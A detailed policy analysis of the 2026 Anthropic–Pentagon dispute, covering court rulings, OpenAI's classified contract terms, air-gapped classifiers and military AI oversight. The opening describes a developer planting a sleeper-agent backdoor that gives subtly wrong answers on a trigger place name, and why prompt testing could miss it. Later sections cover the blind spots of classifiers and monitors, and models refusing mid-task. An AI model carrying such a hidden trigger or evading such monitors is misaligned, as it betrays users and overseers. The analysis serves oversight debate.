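By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, which means training a hidden flaw into it before delivery. One government filing stated that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". ("DoW" is the Department of War.)

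In March, the department told the court that it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not make "unilateral changes" to the Claude systems in use. This doesn't prove that Anthropic could ever make such changes, because a cautious customer would take this precaution either way. The department also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim in the California case that the audit had found any.

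The argument about poisoning is more serious than the one about a kill switch because poisoning doesn't depend on remote access. A developer could plant a sleeper agent, for example by training a model to give subtly wrong answers whenever a particular place name appears.

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, had two main answers to this argument. First, the department tests each new Claude model with prompts like those it plans to use, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw, although it had the opportunity. Second, the department decides when a new model goes into service. Her first answer is weaker than it sounds, because testers who never typed the place name would not find the flaw.

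The government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other black-box AI model, so its worry about Claude also applies to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The only difference the government claimed was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

### What each court found

Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" back-door access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The evidence is strong, although it came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. The department and its contractors run the systems and could have contradicted Ramasamy if he was wrong, but the government offered no evidence against him. The finding covers Claude only as the department was using it, and a different contract could give a developer more access.

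In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority put more weight on the model's unpredictability and its built-in limits. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

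In his majority opinion, Katsas warns that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That could happen without anyone at Anthropic intervening, because a model might refuse a request in the middle of a task. The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

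Neither news report mentions a finding that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The two courts may therefore disagree less about the facts than their opposite results suggest. Lin addressed a claim about remote interference, while the D.C. Circuit's majority worried about limits that Anthropic had built into Claude before delivery.

It is harder to judge how serious that second risk was for Claude Gov. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited the CDC's problem, but the CDC was using the commercial model, which refuses more. Claude Gov still refuses some requests, though, and a commander has good reason to want to know which ones before an operation starts.

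Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". This worry is reasonable when applied to contract terms and built-in refusals, but much less convincing when applied to remote control, since the government had by then stopped claiming that the supplier had it.

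The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, based on its record in three earlier cases.

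### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI claims to have kept the kind of control that Anthropic denies having. In its account of the classified agreement it signed on February 27, 2026, OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of safeguards around its models. It says it will run and update classifiers, and that this will let it "independently verify" that the department does not cross its red lines. The red lines prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

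The deployment is also cloud-only, and OpenAI does not supply copies to run on "edge devices" (machines in the field, such as drones). A drone that lost its connection therefore couldn't keep using an OpenAI model to choose targets. OpenAI's argument that this rules out fully autonomous weapons is slightly overstated, because other software could pass a cloud model's answer to a weapon while the connection lasts. The safeguard therefore also depends on what the department connects to the cloud.

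OpenAI says that other developers reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own design is better. The criticism is reasonable for Claude Gov, whose monitoring program can't block anything. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, quoted in the California ruling, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had said it would drop his company.

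OpenAI has not explained what "full discretion" means in practice. It could mean that cleared OpenAI employees operate the classifiers inside the classified network and can tighten them at will, or only that OpenAI chooses which classifiers to deliver with each model. A new classifier, like a new model, has to cross the air gap, and someone on the government's side has to let it in. OpenAI's discretion is therefore limited if the department or the host can refuse.

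The account also has a limited scope. OpenAI said in March that the agreement doesn't cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a separate one. The account omits the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells in its own Secret and Top Secret clouds. Those models may have different or fewer safeguards.

### What a classifier can report from inside an air gap

A classifier behind an air gap can still block a prompt, show the user a warning or write an entry in a log, but it can't send that entry to OpenAI's headquarters.

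The log stays on the classified network, where the possible readers are the agency's security staff, the host's cleared administrators and any cleared OpenAI employees with access. OpenAI doesn't say which of them receive the classifiers' results. Before anyone took an entry off the network, a government official would have to confirm that it contained nothing classified or approve a version with the classified parts removed.

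A classifier, like the model itself, receives only text. Suppose an analyst attaches 5,000 location records and asks which people met each other last month. The request would look much the same whether the people were foreign soldiers or Americans under illegal surveillance. If the records contain only device numbers, the classifier has little information to distinguish these cases. It would also need the source of the records and the analyst's legal authority, which the integrator's software may not include in the prompt.

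OpenAI's claim of independent verification therefore depends on people as well as software. Its cleared staff would need to read the logs and look up the context without asking permission from the office they were checking. OpenAI's description doesn't establish that they can do any of this.

The February 27 amendment to the contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out the section's entire text before releasing the document to The Intercept. The section might give OpenAI a right to inspect logs, or it might give the department sole responsibility for oversight.

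The released documents on xAI and Google contain no such section, but the two companies may still have oversight rights. The government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, so The Intercept was comparing OpenAI's classified agreement with papers that mostly concern the earlier prototype work.

### Information sharing and embedded engineers

Developers also learn about military use through meetings and staff. The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all include an "information sharing" provision that lets the companies receive test questions based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI.

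In return, the companies give feedback on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and what future ones may do. Google is also to brief it on how adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies join military staff in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined crisis.

These exchanges could tell a developer a lot about what the military wants. A set of test questions about choosing bombing targets, for example, would strongly suggest that the department planned to use the model for targeting. But none of the items The Intercept lists is a record of what users actually asked, so a developer could know about such a plan and still not know whether anyone had carried it out. Similarly, when Bloomberg asked Amodei about a particular airstrike in Iran, he said he didn't know whether Claude had played a part.

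The companies must also forecast the risks of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because a company is judging its own product. She would prefer independent assessment. The department has a practical reason to ask the developers, who know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but it could also seek independent assessments.

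OpenAI's February amendment goes further and places company engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its models. The engineers can work in theatres of operation and at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region such as the Middle East. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that such closeness "casts some doubt" on the limits the developers say they have placed on military use.

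An engineer who helps a command build a targeting tool will know what it is for, which is far more than Anthropic could learn from outside. But the engineer's job is to make the tool work, and one who raises objections may not be welcome for long. Engineers also see only the offices where they are posted. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers might be better placed to look for misuse, but the company says only that they will be "in the loop" and help to improve its systems. It doesn't say how many there are, where they work or what they can inspect.

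### What cleared staff may tell their employer

US secrecy rules limit what these employees can pass on. To receive classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning their official work requires the information.

An OpenAI engineer who saw a military command misuse a model could discuss the details with a cleared colleague on the same project, in a room approved for classified conversations. The engineer could go to prison for putting them in a company email or describing them to an uncleared manager. Even a manager with a clearance would need a project-related reason to hear them.

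A facility clearance, such as the Top Secret one Anthropic obtained, doesn't remove this barrier, because cleared staff still can't share what they learn with the rest of the company.

OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract, which it says it could do if the government broke the terms. But an engineer in the Middle East might know about a breach and be unable to tell the executive who has the power to end the contract, leaving the executive unaware of it. OpenAI could then keep supplying a model for a purpose it had publicly ruled out, without anyone at the company having lied.

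A contract could reduce this problem by naming a cleared senior executive at the developer and stating that this person needs to know about suspected violations. Staff could then lawfully tell the executive, who could end the contract or demand a change without publicly explaining why. OpenAI has not said whether its agreement includes such a provision, though the redacted oversight section would be a natural place for one.

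Staff can share more about faults than about missions. An engineer could probably tell colleagues at headquarters that the model handles a certain file format badly, if a government reviewer agreed that this was unclassified. Such reports should help developers improve their models but won't help them much in detecting misuse.

### Logs that cleared reviewers could inspect

The most direct remedy would be to keep a log inside the classified network and let cleared reviewers read it there. Much of what this requires already exists. Claude Gov recorded risk scores, and the rules for Top Secret systems already require continuous monitoring and, on shared systems, audit records that identify each user. However, public documents describe no reviewer with the right to read these records and the duty to look for misuse of the model.

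In one version of this proposal, the log would store each prompt, the answer, the user's identity and the classifier's score. Reviewers would read all the highest-scoring entries and a random sample of the rest, because a classifier misses some misuse. They could ask the user's office for the legal authority behind a request, which would help with cases like the 5,000 location records. They would report possible violations to an official with the power to act on them.

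A second version would send only summary statistics out of the network. Suppose users ask a model 200,000 questions in a month, the classifier flags 300, and reviewers judge that 12 broke the rules. The developer could receive those three numbers without seeing any prompts. If the number of violations rose to 150 the next month, the developer would know that something had changed, even if it couldn't find out what.

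The numbers could be secret too. A sudden rise in questions about one country might reveal that an operation was coming. Officials could reduce that risk by using broad categories, rounding the figures and releasing them several months late. Each step also makes the figures less useful, particularly for stopping ongoing misuse.

The military has other reasons to object. A complete log of an intelligence agency's questions would be valuable to a foreign spy, and analysts may ask fewer useful questions if they think a company is reading them. Michael also complained that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their red lines. A commander under fire can hardly wait for a company's answer. Reviewing a log the following week would avoid that delay but wouldn't prevent the first misuse.

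Choosing reviewers is harder. The developer's cleared staff understand the model best and would know whether a strange answer came from a fault or a deliberate trick. But their employer wants to keep the contract, and the Pentagon has made clear that it doesn't want a supplier supervising its operations. Government reviewers would avoid that objection, but they would need training in how models fail and independence from the office that uses the model.

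Reviewers would also have to adjust the classifier scores. A classifier trained on public traffic might flag almost every question on a military network, where weapons and surveillance are part of normal work. Reviewers would first have to learn what an ordinary week looks like for each office. The department planned to convene a working group of leading developers, cloud companies and its own policy and operations staff. OpenAI expects the group to discuss privacy and new AI capabilities. The group could also work out who reads the logs, since it would include the companies that build the classifiers, the companies that store the records and the officials who control access to them.

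## Contract limits on use and what enforces them

Anyone who reviews a model's logs for misuse needs rules that define misuse. The law provides some, and a contract can add others. Military AI contracts have taken two approaches. Some prohibit a named use even where the law allows it, as Anthropic's did with mass surveillance of Americans. Others have an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets the department use the model for anything the law permits.

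The choice of contract terms matters most where the law is permissive. For example, a military office might buy the phone-location records of 100,000 Americans from a data broker and ask a model to work out who regularly meets whom. US agencies have bought such data without a warrant, reasoning that buying it is not a search. If they are right and no other rule applies, an "all lawful purposes" clause would allow the request, while Anthropic's prohibition would forbid it.

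### OpenAI's published clauses

On February 28, 2026, OpenAI published extracts from its agreement for classified networks, and on March 2 it added new surveillance terms. Most of the published terms restate existing limits.

| Subject | Published term, in short | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | Gives permission |
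| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where existing rules require human control | Restates existing limits |
| High-stakes decisions | The model may not take over decisions that existing rules reserve for a person | Restates existing limits |
| Private information in intelligence work | Handling must comply with the Constitution and named laws and orders; no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans | Mostly restates existing limits |
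| Domestic law enforcement | Barred except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws permit it | Restates existing limits |
| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Probably adds a limit |

OpenAI says publicly that it will not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids this only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets requirements for their design, testing and approval but does not ban them. If the department lawfully approved a weapon that picks its own targets, this clause would not prevent it from using an OpenAI model in that weapon. OpenAI's refusal to supply models outside the cloud would be a bigger obstacle.

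The term on high-stakes decisions has the same gap. OpenAI gives "social credit" systems as an example in its red line, but the contract covers only decisions that existing rules require a person to approve. A system that scored people automatically would be allowed if no law or policy required a human to approve the scores.

The original surveillance term prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", where U.S. persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. The word "unconstrained" could allow monitoring under some constraint, and the sentence ties the ban to existing legal authorities. The department could also argue that records sold by data brokers are not private.

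The March 2 terms address that last argument. They bar "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially bought data, which would probably rule out the location-records request. But they begin with "consistent with applicable laws", which the department might read as allowing whatever the law allows. They also cover only intentional surveillance, so they would not stop analysts from using a model on Americans' messages collected during surveillance of a foreigner.

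Restating the law in a contract still has some value, because an illegal search would then breach the agreement as well as the Constitution, and OpenAI could end the contract without waiting for a court to rule. But the two sides could disagree about what the law permits, and the published extracts do not name anyone to settle the question.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that the limits would survive a later change in the law. This would add protection, since the department can rewrite its own policies and the president can rewrite executive orders. The published wording only partly supports the claim. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing weapons, but none for "law, regulation, or Department policy". The only dates for the surveillance laws are the years in their names. OpenAI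 may have tied the remaining rules to a date in a clause it did not publish.

Anthropic's flat prohibitions were worded more strictly than these clauses. It is unclear whether OpenAI's terms carried over unchanged into the May 2026 agreements on classified networks.

### Google's and xAI's terms

The detailed terms for Google's and xAI's classified work do not appear to be public. In his January 9 memo, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The May agreements, with companies including Google and SpaceX (now xAI's parent), were for "lawful operational use", so both companies have probably accepted some version of the Pentagon's standard.

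OpenAI asked the department to offer its terms to every developer, but it is not known whether Google or xAI accepted them. If only OpenAI's contract bans using purchased data to track Americans, an office that cannot use ChatGPT for that task may be free to use Gemini or Grok.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the department made "all lawful uses" a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The term also covered the department's contractors. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but the company kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

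Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its main argument about surveillance was legal. Amodei wrote to the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended.

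The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not limit the military more than the law does. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". When Anthropic suggested that the department call the company for exceptions, he took it as a bid to approve individual operations. His distrust grew after the executive asked about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit identify the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

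At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude was a danger to national security, while invoking the Act would imply that it was essential to national security.

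Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He had also offered more than once to help it switch to another supplier.

President Trump announced his government-wide ban on Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. Hegseth announced the designation in a post at 5:14 p.m. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

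Talks continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal.

### Designations under two laws

Hegseth based the formal designations of March 3 on two laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

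| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that followed a 2010 Senate report on supply-chain attacks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Systems covered | The Defense Department's national security systems | Information technology across federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
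| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law also entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delaying them. Neither law lets the Secretary ban contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier.

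### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin first ruled on March 26. Her preliminary injunction blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law while the case continued. It did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers.

The judge issued her final ruling on August 27, deciding nearly every claim for Anthropic. Her central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for calling the company a risk.

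The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The government also claimed to fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. This weakened its case, because agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not have removed that supposed risk.

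Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The department's 2012 instructions under an earlier version of that law described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", which poorly describes a supplier that openly states its terms. The government admitted procedural errors, and the record contained no evidence that it had considered less intrusive measures. It had also acted without first giving Anthropic a proper chance to respond, which violated the company's right to due process.

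Lin ruled for the government on a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against individual agencies. She accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her ruling therefore protects a company from being punished for objecting, but the company can still lose the contract.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

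At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Kelly Dunbar, representing Anthropic, replied that a department that did not trust the company could simply stop doing business with it.

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly than Anthropic did. On this reading, to "manipulate" a product means only to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" its function means to decline to allow it. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so neither act requires bad intentions.

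In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, some of which had blocked government requests. The dispute over the January operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic's inability to access a deployed model did not change his conclusion, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and the company shapes each new version.

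The majority also found that no less intrusive measure would have been enough. It reasoned that examining every main contractor's every use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could make "a clean break". The department had not given advance notice, but the judges held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had received the supporting documents on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth had rejected its request for reconsideration on June 3.

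Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It excluded Anthropic only after he refused the contract term.

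Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", showed that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She did not think Congress intended to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She did not address the First Amendment question because she would have decided the case on the statute.

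The text of the law partly supports each side. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted wider coverage. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word in line with the specific ones before it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the court relied too heavily on a dictionary and that Congress's statements about the law describe a different kind of threat.

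Henderson is more persuasive about the consequences. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading nearly all of them "manipulate" their products. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the concern also applies to companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the department came to dislike OpenAI's classifiers, it could make much the same case against OpenAI.

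### How the two rulings fit together

The courts disagree about why the government acted, but their readings of the statutes do not conflict. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, whose definition is narrower.

Each court emphasised that the conduct the other saw as the cause of the dispute was not new. Katsas noted that Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI safety for years, and Lin noted that it had restricted the use of Claude for years. The new events were the department's demand and Anthropic's public refusal. Because that refusal was both a contract decision and speech, the record does not clearly show which of the two motivated the department.

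The legal tests and the actions under review also differed. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove it would have done the same anyway, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, both of which are harder to explain as a response to a failed negotiation. Her finding of retaliation is most convincing for those measures, while the D.C. Circuit's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to remove Claude from the department's own systems.

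The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now. It bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Lin's judgment lifted the wider bans, so other agencies may buy Claude and defence contractors may use it in unrelated business.

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where the parties agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the majority "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). No settlement appears to have been announced as of early December.

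### What a developer can do about a suspected breach

A developer that suspects a breach can negotiate, withhold new versions of its model, end the contract or sue. All four are harder in a classified cloud, where the developer may never get proof.

Negotiation is the developer's easiest option. The two sides could discuss a doubtful use in private, and the developer might learn that it had misunderstood. But the Anthropic dispute is a discouraging precedent, because the government made one executive's question to a contractor part of its case against the company. A contract could reduce the risk of asking by giving the developer a right to ask and naming the official who must answer.

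Withholding updates puts pressure on the department slowly, because the existing model keeps working as it falls behind its rivals. Standard federal procurement contracts require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, so a developer that stopped could be in breach. OpenAI's 2025 deal, however, is a prototype agreement, a more flexible type that lets the parties write their own rules. The D.C. Circuit's decision adds another risk. If a supplier's influence over future versions can make it a supply-chain risk, using that influence to win a dispute would strengthen the department's case.

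OpenAI mentions termination as the remedy and describes no intermediate step, such as suspending one office's access or bringing in an arbitrator. A developer will hesitate to abandon a large contract over one improper search, so the threat of termination may deter only gross or repeated violations.

If a developer leaves a contract early, the government may not stop using its model immediately, as the six-month phase-out demanded of Anthropic shows. It would be safer for the developer to decline to renew the contract when it expires. Even Thayer, who defends the Pentagon, writes that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business".

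A lawsuit for breach of contract would probably come too late to prevent harm. A company that sues the United States over a contract can usually win money but not an order to stop the breach, and the evidence here would be secret. The developer may also have no contract with the department. Anthropic's usage policy for military work bound the partner companies that supplied Claude, so Anthropic would probably have had to sue one of its own customers for breach.

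Anthropic's two cases challenged the government's punishment of the company for refusing new terms, and neither court had to decide whether the department had misused Claude. The cases do show how much a dispute can cost a developer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The risk of such losses might deter a smaller developer from even asking about a suspected breach.

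### Who should set the limits

The best argument for "all lawful purposes" is that rules for the armed forces should come from the president and Congress, whom voters elect and who answer for the results, rather than from unelected executives such as Amodei and Sam Altman. If each supplier added its own moral rules, what the military could do would depend on which model an office used, and could change when a supplier replaced its chief executive.

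A practical argument against these limits is that terms such as "mass surveillance" have no settled meaning, and officers need to know before an operation whether they may use a tool. Anthropic apparently suggested that the department telephone to ask for an exception, which is the hardest part of its position to defend.

A contract term agreed in advance leaves the decision with elected government. Officials can reject the term, buy from someone else or ask Congress for new powers, and the Pentagon did find other suppliers. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning, based on its own tests, about what its models couldn't safely do. Manufacturers often give buyers such warnings. The Pentagon could reasonably have asked to run its own tests and to revisit the limit as the models improved.

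The surveillance limit, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether Claude works well, since a better model lets an agency learn more from data it can lawfully buy. Congress wrote the main surveillance laws when following many people took many analysts, and the cost of employing them limited surveillance. A model removes much of that cost, so surveillance can expand without anyone voting to expand it.

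OpenAI's March 2 terms are some evidence that "all lawful purposes" does not rule out tracking Americans with purchased data. If it did, the parties would have had less reason to add a sentence about such tracking. By agreeing to that sentence, the department also showed that it could accept some limits beyond existing law, despite its stated objection to Anthropic's. The department may have found the wording easier to accept because it refers to applicable laws and gives OpenAI no role in approving exceptions. It may also have trusted OpenAI more.

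Fifteen of the sixteen outside briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion supported Anthropic, including briefs from retired senior officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. This support doesn't make Anthropic right about the law, but evidently some people who share the Pentagon's interest in a strong military, such as the retired officers, did not see a supplier's limits as a threat to it.

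Contract terms are a poor substitute for legislation. They bind only the parties, who can keep the wording secret or change it at the next renewal. They also stop applying when the department changes supplier. Anthropic's flat ban on mass surveillance no longer covered the department's classified work once other companies' models replaced Claude, although Congress had not changed surveillance law.

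## Oversight inside the executive branch

Rules that the executive branch sets for itself apply to every supplier's model, so they don't lapse when the Pentagon replaces one company with another. But a president can withdraw them at any time. In June 2026 President Trump withdrew the main AI rules for classified systems and ordered new ones within 90 days. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the new rules. Some officials still have a legal right to inspect classified systems, though several of their offices have lost leaders or staff since January 2025.

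### Where the civilian rules stop

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 focuses on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it and train its operators. An agency can waive these requirements but must publicly report and justify the waiver, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

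M-25-21 does not apply to models in classified clouds. The legal guide *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* says the memo "explicitly carves out the use of AI in a National Security System", and every model in a classified cloud is part of such a system. OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, has a similar exemption. M-25-21's list of high-impact subjects nonetheless includes information "marked as sensitive or classified by the Federal Government", so a civilian system that affects the safety of classified information could count as high-impact even though the system that holds the information is exempt.

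That exemption depends on the system rather than the agency. Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) mentions only "certain exclusions" for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so some of the memo's requirements probably apply to an ordinary AI office assistant on GenAI.mil.

The public inventories of AI uses have a broader exemption. Civilian agencies list their uses every year, and the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) is detailed enough to mention AI that plans travel routes or unlocks smartphones. It required an inventory from each agency "except for the Department of Defense and elements of the Intelligence Community", so the Pentagon doesn't have to list even unclassified uses, such as a chatbot that fills out travel forms.

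Pentagon officials reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. A use case is one scenario in which the department uses AI, so a single entry could be a major targeting program or a small office tool. The total doesn't show how many use cases involve a government edition or run on classified networks.

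The government has a good reason to keep some entries secret, because a list of an intelligence agency's AI uses could reveal to an adversary what the agency collects and how fast it can analyse the information. That is a weaker reason for leaving out unclassified office tools.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a civilian office in the National Archives, oversees how agencies protect secrets, and its rules apply inside classified systems. In a March 2026 notice, it gave agencies guidance on handling classified and other sensitive information with AI tools (ISOO, 2026). The guidance is about protecting information, so an agency could follow it fully and still use a model for an unlawful search.

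### The 2024 framework and its replacement

President Biden tried to fill the gap in October 2024 with a national security memorandum (NSM-25), the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules.

The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as by joining a protest, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also banned them from taking humans out of the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It allowed a second list of high-impact uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, only if agencies followed minimum practices, including a risk assessment, realistic testing, human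 oversight and continued monitoring.

The framework required agencies to keep an annual inventory of high-impact AI uses and called for annual reports from the officials who oversee privacy and civil liberties. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the minimum practices, but an inspector would at least have had a list of systems to examine and a set of steps to check.

Trump replaced these rules on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum doesn't name the framework, but that phrase almost certainly includes it, because the Biden administration wrote the framework to carry out a section of NSM-25.

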